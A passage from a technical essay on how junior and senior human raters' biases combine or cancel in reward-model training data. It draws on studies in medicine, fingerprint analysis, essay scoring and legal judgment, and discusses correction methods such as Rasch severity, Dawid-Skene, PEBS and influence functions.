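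When both groups rate too high, as in the last column, every junior in the pool makes the bias worse. In practice, physicians and students both overestimated the risks of disease, and the routine and non-routine mammogram readers in Barcelona both flagged too many women.

*Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) describes a mechanism that would give both groups' errors the same sign. Everyone in a crowd has some shared information, and better-informed judges also have evidence of their own. Suppose the shared information leads people who know nothing else to estimate 0.6 too high. Judges who give their own evidence two thirds of the weight will still be 0.2 too high on average, because the other third comes from the shared information. The last column of the table shows these biases. A popular but exaggerated claim about a medicine could have this effect if lay raters believe it and specialists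 only partly discount it.

As a remedy, Rilling proposes asking judges to also predict each other's answers, then using the gap between predictions and answers to move the estimate further than any average could.

### Beating a randomly chosen rater

Research on the wisdom of crowds can sound more encouraging than this, because a wise crowd only has to beat a randomly picked member on expected squared error. For a fixed true value, the condition that Davis-Stober and colleagues set is

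(bias of the average)² + variance of the average ≤ average over members of (bias² + variance)

If all members have equal weight, the squared error of their average rating is never larger than the expected squared error of one member picked at random, with each equally likely to be picked. This is because the average rating's error is never larger than the average size of the members' errors, and squaring makes large individual errors count disproportionately. The pool can do worse than a single member if the choice favours better members, for instance by always picking a senior.

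The table applies this to a pool of two juniors and three seniors, with the same noise as before. The figures are expected squared errors.

| Who rates | Juniors +0.6, seniors −0.4 | Juniors +0.6, seniors +0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One member picked at random | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| All five, averaged | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Five seniors instead | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Five juniors instead | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The mixed pool is wise in both columns. It beats five seniors only when the biases have opposite signs.

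Seniors are often scarce, however, so adding juniors can be worthwhile even if everyone rates too high. In the second column, a single senior has an expected squared error of 0.68. Adding two juniors raises the bias from 0.20 to 0.47 but reduces the expected squared error to 0.43, because averaging three ratings greatly reduces the noise. This helps someone who needs an accurate score for one answer, but is less useful for training a reward model on thousands of answers, where noise also averages out across similar answers but bias remains.

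In medicine, groups of non-experts have matched or outperformed single experts. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, single non-experts identified 58.6% of lesions correctly and groups of eight identified 68.5%, about the same as single experts (68.4%). Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that groups of non-specialists outperformed individual specialists, even on cases in the specialists' own field. Both results compare a group with one expert, and in the skin study too few experts had seen each image to determine how a group of experts would have done.

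In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) compared groups with their best member. They used existing judgments from 13 people who read 300 X-rays of the lower spine and 14 people who read MRI scans. In groups of three, a majority vote did better than the average member. It beat the best member only if the three had similar skill, meaning that their scores for sensitivity plus specificity differed by less than about 0.17 on average. With larger differences, the best reader did better alone. A pool that combines junior and senior raters is more likely to have such differences.

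Davis-Stober and colleagues also conclude that the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgments differ most from everyone else's, and ideally correlate negatively with them. This conclusion applies to errors that vary from one judgment to the next. Constant biases of +0.6 and −0.4 cancel in the right mix whether or not the judgments are correlated.

### A pool that seems indifferent

In the literary reading study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the two groups really did lean in opposite directions, with trained readers choosing the prompted AI text about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. If trained readers supply a share e of the judgments, the pool chooses the AI text at a rate of

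pooled rate = 26.5% × e + 57.4% × (1 − e)

A mixed pool of trained and untrained readers chooses AI text 50% of the time when about 24% of the readers are trained. With fewer trained readers the pool favours AI text, and with more it favours human text. An equal mix chooses the AI text 42% of the time.

At 24%, the pool appears indifferent between the two kinds of text, although neither group was. A reward model fitted to these choices would give both kinds the same average reward. The mix has hidden the groups' disagreement without removing any error, and a slightly different mix would have hidden it less well.

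Conflicting preferences can also have side effects. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. One plausible reason is that when raters' choices split evenly on the feature they disagree about, even a weak link between those choices and something irrelevant becomes the easiest pattern to learn.

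*PrefMoE* (2026) reports a related problem in simulated control tasks, which differ greatly from chatbot answers. Several reward models got worse as the number of raters with differing criteria grew from 10 to 100, while the total number of comparisons stayed the same. The performance of the paper's own method hardly changed. That method learns which of several sub-models to use, so it doesn't have to fit every rater with the same set of rewards.

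A dataset that is balanced on one question can also be biased on another. Suppose half the users in a dataset support a policy and half oppose it, and raters prefer answers that agree with whichever user is asking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that a reward model can learn from such data to favor agreement. Similarly, junior and senior raters might disagree about which answers are right but all prefer a confident tone, and pooling them would not remove that preference.

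### Cancellation on average and on each item

For errors to cancel on every item, the pool's average weight on each feature must match the reference weight. In the invented example of the smooth and original answers from the section on quality, juniors gave clarity 80% of the weight and seniors gave it 30%, while its weight in the reference value was 50%. A pool with 40% juniors matches the reference, because its average weight on clarity is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. The errors then cancel on both answers and on any other that differs only in the example's two features.

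This works because the two weights add up to 100%, so correcting one corrects the other. But raters may also respond to length, which the reference value ignores. If juniors add 0.3 points to long answers and seniors add 0.1, no mix removes the bias, and a pool with 40% juniors overrates long answers by 0.18 points. If seniors instead subtracted 0.1 points, the bias would disappear at 25% juniors, but the weight on clarity would then be too low. A single proportion can't cancel the errors on several features unless the ratio of the two groups' errors is the same for each feature.

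Errors can also cancel over a dataset without cancelling on any item. Suppose one person rates each answer, with juniors rating a random 40% and seniors the rest. The average error over the dataset is zero, but the junior ratings are still 0.6 too high on average and the senior ratings 0.4 too low.

This may not matter much for a reward model trained on these scores. The model learns from many similar answers, some rated by juniors and some by seniors, so with enough data its predictions approach the pooled average. This requires assigning answers to raters at random, so that neither group's errors are concentrated in one kind of answer.

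These errors matter more when someone uses individual labels directly. If a developer deletes every answer rated below 4, a senior may rate an answer worth 4.2 at 3.8, which removes it, while a junior may rate one worth 3.5 at 4.1, which keeps it. Labeling errors in a test set cause the same problem. The stable ranking of six models in Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers is therefore not evidence that the individual labels were reliable.

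### Votes and vetoes

Developers often combine ratings by majority vote, but the argument that errors cancel assumes an average. A vote keeps only which side has more support and discards how strongly raters lean, so it exaggerates a consistent lean.

Suppose five general readers judge the same pair independently, each with a 57.4% chance of choosing the AI text. Three or more of them choose it with probability

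10 × 0.574³ × 0.426² + 5 × 0.574⁴ × 0.426 + 0.574⁵ ≈ 64%

With 101 readers, the probability is about 93%. The lean rises from 0.30 in log-odds for one reader to 0.56 for a panel of five, so a reward model trained on the majority labels would learn a gap nearly twice as large. Real pairs vary, and majority voting exaggerates the lean on each one separately.

Fingerprint analysis shows how experience changes the effect of voting. In *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, Tangen, Kent and Searston (2020) gave 36 professional examiners and 36 novices 48 pairs of prints. Half the pairs came from the same finger, and the rest were very similar prints from different fingers. The table shows how often people with unlimited time wrongly said that prints from different fingers matched.

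| Group | One person | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 2.8% | 0% |
| Novices | 60% | 79% |

Voting lowered the examiners' error rate because examiners were usually right, and raised the novices' because novices were usually wrong. If all pairs were equally difficult and novices judged independently, a vote of three would raise a 60% error rate to 65%. The observed rise to 79% is larger but uncertain, because it comes from only 24 pairs, each judged by just three novices without a time limit. With 20 seconds per pair, novices were wrong about 50% of the time both individually and when 35 of them voted, probably because they made the same mistakes on the same pairs.

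If three novices and two examiners voted independently, with the individual error rates in the table, the panel would wrongly match about 24% of the different-finger pairs. A single examiner would do far better, because both groups' errors on these pairs are false matches and the novices have the majority.

Voting works well when most members of a group are usually right. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined independent assessments of mammograms by majority vote and by quorum, which recalls a woman once a set number of radiologists flag her. Both rules caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did.

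With a quorum of one, any rater can block an answer by flagging it, which some safety teams might want. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* shows how this rule adds false alarms in a study of 99,013 mammograms. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second readers, who couldn't see the first readers' decisions, recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 didn't. Under this rule, a lenient reader can't offset a strict one's false alarms, and adding raters can only increase the number of flags, whatever their experience.

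### Sending hard items to seniors

Because seniors are expensive, a developer may have juniors rate answers to easy questions and seniors rate answers to hard ones. The sign of the error then depends on the question's difficulty. Suppose 40% of the answers are to easy questions and juniors rate them 0.6 points too high, while seniors rate the rest 0.4 points too low. The average error is still zero. But a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score an answer to a hard question a full point lower than an equally good answer to an easy one, and more data would make it reproduce that gap more precisely.

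Having one person judge both responses in a comparison would cancel these constant errors, but not a lean toward or against AI-style text. If general readers judged the easy writing prompts and trained writers the hard ones, the reward model could learn to favour AI-style text on easy prompts and penalise it on hard ones. With the reward gaps and optimisation strength from the previous section (β = 2), the chatbot would write AI-style text 65% of the time on easy prompts and 12% of the time on hard ones.

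The usual defence of routing is that seniors are more accurate on hard items. If they are, routing may reduce total error even though it prevents cancellation. Kurvers and colleagues' result supports using the best reader alone when skills differ a lot. But this defence depends on the seniors' accuracy, which the developer would have to check, and no longer on their errors offsetting the juniors'.

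Routing also requires a way to identify hard items. In Jha's data, how close the two compared models were in quality hardly affected how often experts and crowdworkers disagreed. Their majority labels differed on 48.1% of comparisons in the most closely matched third, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% in the most widely separated third, though these levels depend on how one breaks ties. Sending experts only the most closely matched third would therefore have missed most of the disputed items.

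Another common rule is to send an item to a senior rater when two juniors disagree. This works for noise but not for a shared bias, because juniors who make the same mistake agree with each other. If two novices judged the fingerprints independently at the error rate above, they would both wrongly declare a match on 36% of the different-finger pairs (0.6²), and no examiner would see those pairs.

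Finally, routing can give one person a lot of influence. In another of Arbuzov's simulations, companies pass applicants through two panels of eight and then make a final cut. When panel members' biases are independent, giving the final cut to one executive instead of a third panel increases the variation between companies in one group's share of hires from 8.4 to 13.9 percentage points, because the executive's personal bias isn't averaged with anyone else's. The same would be true of a single senior who rates all the hard medical answers.

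### When juniors can see senior ratings

The mixing formula assumes that juniors report their own judgment. Suppose instead that they see the seniors' rating and move a fraction c of the way towards it. With the original biases of +0.6 and −0.4:

1. The juniors' bias becomes (1 − c) × 0.6 + c × (−0.4) = 0.6 − c.
2. In a pool with 40% juniors, the pooled bias becomes 0.4 × (0.6 − c) + 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.4c.
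3. If juniors move halfway (c = 0.5), the pool is 0.2 too low.

The mix whose errors used to cancel now has half the seniors' error. Cancelling the errors again would take 80% juniors, and if juniors copied the seniors completely, no mix of the two would help. Copying also makes the raters agree more, so their ratings look more reliable even though they are less independent.

Breast screening provides evidence that readers do influence each other. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms were each read by two people. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had not recalled her, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether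 or not they could see the decision.

The influence therefore went only towards recall. It also kept some cases from further review, because disagreements went to arbitration and agreements usually didn't. The study was observational, and the screening centres that hid the first decision differed in other ways. Even their first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, recalled slightly fewer women.

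Unlike those figures, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) separates readers by experience. It covers 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, read by 11 people with 1 to 20 years' experience. Second readers could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Agreement was higher when the first reader was more experienced than when the second reader was (agreement had a correlation of −0.395 with the second reader's advantage in years).

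If both readers in a pair judged independently, their agreement shouldn't depend on who went first, but it did for four of the ten readers whom the researchers could test. So experienced readers being right more often may not fully explain why second readers agreed with them more when they went first. Nobody recorded whether second readers had looked at the earlier opinion.

De Vries and colleagues found no significant link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, so deference did no visible harm. They caution that this doesn't rule out harm, partly because they had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings. Copying may even help on a particular case if the senior reader is usually right. But it weakens the argument for cancellation, which depends on the juniors' errors remaining different from the seniors'.

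Trainees sometimes follow others even when those others are plainly wrong. *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* describes an experiment in which most medical students on clinical placements put a needle into the wrong part of a simulated knee after seeing holes there from earlier attempts. In another experiment, most medical and nursing students reported incorrect vital signs after hearing people working with the researchers give the same values. Both tasks were clinical, and raters who never meet their senior colleagues may feel less pressure to conform.

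Tangen and colleagues compared three rules for groups of fingerprint examiners, which were to take the most experienced examiner's answer, the most confident examiner's answer, or the majority vote. All three improved on individual examiners, and the majority vote improved on them the most.

### Whether discussion reduces bias

Seeing a senior's score is different from hearing the reasons for it. An average always lies between the group's lowest and highest estimates, but people who exchange arguments can find a mistake they all made and settle on an answer none of them started with.

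Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested this on an audience of 5,180 people. Everyone privately estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, discussed four of the eight questions for a minute each and agreed on answers. The groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' first estimates (p = 0.03). The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual estimates.

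Answering the questions a second time can't explain the improvement, because people also revised their answers to the four questions they hadn't discussed, and averaging those revisions reduced the error by less than 3%. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said sharing arguments contributed most to their decisions. So the strict version of the cancellation argument is wrong to treat every kind of contact between raters as harmful.

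Discussion has done less for judgments of AI output. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people without expertise in the subject read a debate between two AI systems and decided which was defending the true statement. Among those who then discussed it in small groups, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

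Carro and colleagues report larger gains from voting without discussion, with accuracy rising from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. The final accuracy is almost the same as with discussion, and the gain is larger mainly because the voting groups started lower. The results give no reason to think discussion made these judgments worse, but it didn't improve them either.

The same paper found that panels of AI judges tended to conform. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time but a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of three different models, the pattern reversed (18.7% for correct answers and 25.8% for wrong ones), although with so few judges the reversal could be chance. The reversal was clearer with seven judges, and those mixed panels became more accurate after discussion, rising from 58.3% to 64.3%.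 This fits the idea that discussion helps when people know different things, which is one reason to want both junior and senior raters on a panel.

However, neither experiment involved differences in rank, and the people in the audience had no professional reason to defer to each other. Doctors interviewed for *Medical residents’ perceptions of group biases in medical decision making* described groups in which "the decision is made by the most senior member of the team" and juniors keep their doubts to themselves, although some said that certain consultants did want to hear from juniors. A discussion like that would move the juniors' ratings towards the seniors' without testing the seniors' reasons. To find out whether raters are deferring to rank, a developcould collect their ratings of items with known answers before and after a discussion, and check whether the seniors ever change their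 minds when a junior is right.

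## How to measure and correct bias linked to experience

Correcting each group's ratings directly, instead of relying on a mix of raters, takes data that many preference datasets lack.

### What to record

| Data | What a developer can't determine without it |
|---|---|
| An identifier for each rater | How much of the error is personal bias and how much is noise |
| Each rater's experience | Whether bias changes with experience |
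| Items that both groups rate | Whether a group scores lower because it is stricter or because it got worse answers |
| Items with a known answer | Whether either group scores too high or too low |

Datasets should record rater experience in several fields, such as years in the profession, number of items rated and training on the rubric. Among radiologists in Barcelona, age and specialisation were associated with opposite shifts in thresholds, so a single "senior" label would have hidden both.

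Raters don't all have to see the same items. If Ana and Ben share some items, and Ben and Chloe share others, Ben's ratings link Ana's to Chloe's. Assigning items at random also works with enough data, because each group of raters then gets equally good answers on average.

When estimating a group's average bias, the number of raters usually matters more than the number of ratings. Suppose personal biases within the group have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.8. If 10 raters each score 48 items with known answers, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.16. If 40 raters each score 12 items, the total is still 480 ratings, but the standard error falls to 0.09.

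### Severity in a speaking test

Language testers estimate severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to Linacre (1989):

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = performance − task difficulty − rater severity − step difficulty

P_k is the chance that a rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the chance of the score just below. The step difficulty is how hard it is to get from the lower score to the higher one. All the terms are in log-odds units (logits). *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the same model for human and AI raters of text summaries.

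Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore (2022), in *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment*, applied the model to 164 English teachers in Malaysia. Using a scale from 0 to 5, each teacher scored recordings of six pupils for vocabulary, grammar and, in one task, communicative competence. The study covers ratings of people's speech, not AI output.

| Experience of rating the national exam | Teachers | Severity (logits) | Average score |
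|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | −0.20 | 2.8 |
| 1–3 years | 44 | −0.06 | 2.5 |
| 4–6 years | 57 | 0.03 | 2.4 |

The most experienced teachers were the strictest, but only slightly. The full gap between them and teachers with no experience was 0.23 logits. If one of the most experienced teachers has a 50% chance of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores, a teacher with no experience has about a 56% chance. Given the published step difficulties, the gap amounts to about a tenth of a point on the 0–5 scale.

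The raw averages differ by about a third of a point. Some of that difference may come from which pupils each group scored. The model had a term for each teacher as well as each group, so the teacher terms may include some of the experience gap.

Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore report statistically significant differences between the experience groups, but their standard errors of 0.03 assume that every rating is independent. Severity varied far more among teachers with the same experience than between the groups, and each group contained six to eight distinguishable levels of severity. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a standard deviation of about 1 logit within each group. If the sample is counted in teachers rather than ratings, the standard error of the 0.23 gap is about 0.18, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

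The study's other results are no firmer. Severity estimates rose with teaching experience, from −0.10 for teachers with up to 10 years in the classroom to −0.07 for those with 11 to 20 and 0.02 for those with more than 20, but the paper's discussion describes severity as falling. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.01 for these differences, but its chi-square of 7.3 with two degrees of freedom corresponds to about 0.03. Teachers who had attended rater training were about as severe as those who hadn't (−0.07 against −0.01, p = 0.08).

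Even a precise estimate of severity is only relative:

1. Add 0.5 to every pupil's performance and 0.5 to every rater's severity.
2. The two changes cancel in the formula, so every predicted score stays the same.
3. The ratings therefore can't distinguish strong pupils with harsh raters from weaker pupils with lenient ones.

Subtracting each rater's severity brings everyone to the average rater's standard. If the average rater is too lenient, every corrected score is too.

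The same applies when the scale comes from one group and the raters from another. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed AI raters on a scale fitted to people's ratings of hate speech. All the AI raters had lower severity values than the median person, which on that scale means they flagged content more readily. The result can't show whether the AI raters flagged too much or people flagged too little.

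### What novice raters notice

The Rasch formula gives each rater one severity for all items, but the severity of student teachers in Seoul varied from item to item. In *Where Student Teachers Struggle*, Kim (2026) had 161 of them score three argumentative essays by ninth-grade pupils on four criteria, each from 0 to 10. Kim compared their scores with the consensus of three teachers who had at least ten years' experience.

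The students scored the weak essay 0.89 points too high on average and the middling one 1.39 too high, but the strong one 0.69 too low. Their average error was +0.53. Subtracting that from every score would reduce the errors on the first two essays to +0.36 and +0.86, but increase the error on the strong essay to −1.22.

The students' errors also depended on the criterion. On the weak essay, they overrated focus (a clear stance and a unified argument) by 3.12 points but underrated language use by 0.39. According to earlier research that Kim reviews, novices pay too much attention to grammar and mechanics and let their opinion of one criterion affect the others. Experienced raters tend to gather more information before they decide. These differences could explain why the students noticed the weak essay's language errors but not its lack of focus. They don't explain why the students overrated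 the middling essay's language by 1.75 points.

In other studies, experienced raters are the ones who focus on grammar. Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore cite research in which new teachers gave high marks while experienced ones penalised every detail of sub-skills such as grammar. They also cite findings that new raters are more variable, with some too harsh and others too lenient. A developer therefore can't tell from the literature which way experience will bias ratings. Chatbots rarely make grammatical mistakes, so raters who rely on grammar might find little to criticise in a chatbot's answers, but neither study tested this.

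Kim's reference scores could themselves be biased. Before settling on final scores, the three experts agreed only moderately well (an intraclass correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect). If they exaggerated the differences between essays, some of the students' apparent bias towards the middle comes from the experts' scores. The study also used one essay at each level, so the results may reflect those particular essays.

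### Why a reliability score can't represent direction

Researchers normally assume that the reliability parameter β, which multiplies the reward gap, is positive. Lowering a positive β moves every prediction towards 50% but never past it, so the model always predicts that raters will choose the answer with the higher reward more than half the time. Liu and colleagues instead allow β to be any real number.

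Trained readers chose the prompted AI text 27% of the time, while general readers chose it 57% of the time. If the AI text's reward advantage were the same in every pair, no positive values of β could produce both figures. A negative β for one group would fit the data, but it would also predict that this group prefers wrong answers to right ones.

Fitting the model anyway, with a single reward gap and β at zero or above, would match one group's preference and treat the other group as choosing at random. The trained readers' preference is so much stronger that the fit would treat general readers as random unless they supplied more than about 91% of the judgments. Above that share, the fit would favour the AI text and treat the trained readers as random, even though they agreed with each other much more than the general readers did.

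Because 27% and 57% are averages over many pairs, a difference in β alone could produce both. Suppose the AI text's advantage is +10 in 27% of pairs and −1 in the rest. Raters with β = 10 respond to even the small differences and choose the AI text 27% of the time. Raters with β = 0.2 respond mostly to the large ones and choose it 57% of the time. A developer can test for this by comparing the two groups on individual pairs, since groups that differ only in a positive β must lean the same way on each pair.

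In *The Expertise Problem*, an early treatment of expertise in RLHF, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β vary with the question, so that a rater could be reliable on one subject and not on another. They tested the idea with four simulated raters and two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and walking. Asking the most reliable rater each time, instead of a random one, raised the final reward from 396 to 756 on pole balancing and from 259 to 890 on walking. The pole-balancing result varied widely over its five runs.

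All the simulated raters shared the same preferences and had a positive β, so their errors were noise. The simulation also gave the algorithm each rater's β, which a developer would have to estimate. If the developer estimates β from agreement with a biased reference, the algorithm will choose the raters who most share that bias.

### Models that can represent direction

For labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", a confusion matrix records how often a rater gives each label when each one is correct. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, traces this kind of model to Dawid and Skene (1979). Suppose 20% of answers are harmful, and two raters judge independently:

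- The junior flags 90% of harmful answers and 40% of harmless ones.
- The senior flags 60% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones.

If only the junior flags an answer, the odds that it is harmful are (0.2/0.8) × (0.9/0.4) × (0.4/0.95), or about 0.24, a 19% chance. If only the senior flags it, the chance is 33%. If both do, it is 87%. A majority vote would treat the first two cases as ties.

Dawid and Skene's method can estimate the matrices without known answers:

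1. Guess each item's true label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate each rater's matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true label.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results settle.

The method assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. If most raters share a bias, step 1 builds it into the estimated true labels, and later steps may never remove it. For example, the fingerprint novices usually declared a match between similar prints from different fingers. If they made up most of the pool, the examiners could appear to be wrong.

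For scores, the simplest correction is a group offset, which subtracts each group's average error on items with known answers. In the running example, juniors average 3.6, seniors average 2.6 and the true value is 3.0. If the reference value is mistakenly set at 3.2, the measured biases are +0.4 and −0.6. Subtracting them moves both averages to 3.2, so the groups agree but are both 0.2 too high. An offset can't correct a bias that changes with the item, as it did among the student teachers.

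For comparisons, the model needs a separate bias, w, towards each feature, x, for each group:

log-odds of choosing A over B = r(A) − r(B) + w × (x_A − x_B)

The personalised reward models that Liu and colleagues describe work similarly. They use information about the rater, which could include experience, to adjust the weight on each feature of an answer.

Such a model can fit both groups of readers, whose log-odds of choosing the AI text were −1.01 and +0.30. But the data determine only the difference between their biases, 1.31. The rest depends on how much better the AI text really is:

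| True advantage of the AI text | Trained readers' bias | General readers' bias |
|---|---|---|
| −1.01 | 0 | +1.31 |
| 0 | −1.01 | +0.30 |
| +0.50 | −1.51 | −0.20 |

The direction of a measured bias depends on the reference against which ratings are compared. For literary quality, there may be no single correct reference, and Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average preference, a subgroup's or an individual's. For medical accuracy, pairs of answers with known errors could provide the reference. Those pairs should vary accuracy and style independently, so that the correct answer isn't always the longer or more cautious one.

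### Correcting individual raters

Group corrections ignore personal bias, while separate corrections for individuals can be unreliable when each has rated only a few items. PEBS is a compromise. It fits a line for each rater,

score = slope × reward + offset + noise,

and then moves the rater's slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the uncertainty of that estimate. Suppose a rater's offset appears to be 12 points above average. If τ² and V are both 100, PEBS uses 6 points. After four times as many ratings, V falls to about 25 and PEBS uses 9.6.

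Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 people's scores for chatbot answers in PRISM, a public dataset with a 0–100 scale. The typical error in predicting a person's other scores fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%. Most of this improvement came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. Separate lines without the adjustment reduced it by 7.0%. On the harm scores from *PLURIHARMS*, PEBS reduced the error by 9.7%.

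PEBS didn't change how often the reward model picked the answer that people preferred (68.3%), because it adjusts scores using a line with a positive slope, which never changes which of two answers scores higher. PEBS therefore can't correct a bias towards a feature such as length.

The method also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It needed about five ratings per person to be useful, and with three it did worse than a single line for everyone. In tests that grouped scores by prompt instead of by rater, the error more than doubled with two of four base models. On MultiPref, the dataset with expert and crowd labels, a formula for forecasting the method's benefit predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

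Raj also checked whether the offsets and slopes varied with age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English, but didn't check experience. After correction for multiple tests, only gender was related to the offsets, and it explained 1.8% of their variation. Newcomers could be a particular problem because they have few ratings, and PEBS treats such raters most like the average rater. Moving them towards the average for other newcomers might work better, but Raj didn't test that.

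The measured improvement is in predicting each rater's scores, including their bias. Making the scores less biased would require removing each rater's offset, which is measured relative to the average rater. In a pool with 80% juniors (bias +0.6) and 20% seniors (bias −0.4), the average is 0.4 too high. Removing the offsets would leave everyone's scores 0.4 too high, including those of the seniors, which were originally 0.4 too low.

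### Finding biased labels

Influence functions look for suspicious labels instead of suspicious raters, so they don't need rater identities. They estimate how a reward model's error on a small trusted set would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence = −∇L · H⁻¹∇ℓ

∇L is how the error on the trusted set changes with the model's parameters, and ∇ℓ is how the penalty for that one label changes with them. H describes how sharply the total training penalty curves. A positive influence means the label makes the model worse on the trusted set.

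Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, planted biased labels among 15,000 comparisons. They reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers in one test and 4.2% to favour sycophantic answers in another. A randomly chosen planted label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen other label about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% by chance.

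People also checked the 100 original labels that the method flagged as most suspicious, and judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 tied. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The method is therefore good at choosing labels for review, but automatically reversing the 100 most suspicious would have introduced almost as many errors as it fixed.

Another experiment simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who weighted correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. Using 432 comparisons labelled by Alice, the researchers identified which of Bob's labels most helped or harmed the reward model and adjusted his weights accordingly. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2 points.

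No real novice took part, and Bob shared Alice's scores on each quality. A real novice may give correctness the right weight but fail to recognise a mistake. Min and colleagues also point out that people are unlikely to revise their judgment based on thousands of influence scores.

What counts as a bias depends on the trusted set. To find labels that favoured length, the researchers used pairs in which the better answer was short. If senior raters label the trusted set and tend to favour cautious answers, the method will flag juniors' labels that don't, even where the juniors are right. The trusted set also has to resemble the training data. When it came from another dataset, the 80% figure for length fell to 62%.

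### Comparisons or rubrics

Developers could also ask raters to compare answers instead of scoring them, since a rater who is equally severe on every answer will still rank them the same way. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether comparisons also produce better judgments than rubrics. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers with 3 to 35 years' experience scored answers to some tasks with detailed rubrics and compared pairs of answers to others.

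The lawyers chose the answer intended to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. Their rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric took 4.7.

| Years of experience | Lawyers | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
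| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Comparisons did better at every level of experience, but didn't remove the differences between levels. The most senior lawyers agreed least with the intended order under both methods. The groups are small, so a few unusual lawyers could have produced much of the pattern.

The reference also has a serious flaw. The intended better answer was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so someone who always chose the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the weaker answer with one longer than the excellent answer. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

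If length helped the excellent answer before the change as much as it hurt it afterwards, the rate without any effect of length is the midpoint, 57.0%. Under that assumption, length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage over chance. Some of this may not be bias, because longer legal answers may be better, for instance if they cover more exceptions.

The most senior lawyers' 55.7% is close to that midpoint. They may have been worse at recognising quality or less influenced by length. Yang and colleagues don't report the length-reversed results by experience. If senior lawyers were less influenced by length, reversing it should change their choices less than those of their junior colleagues.
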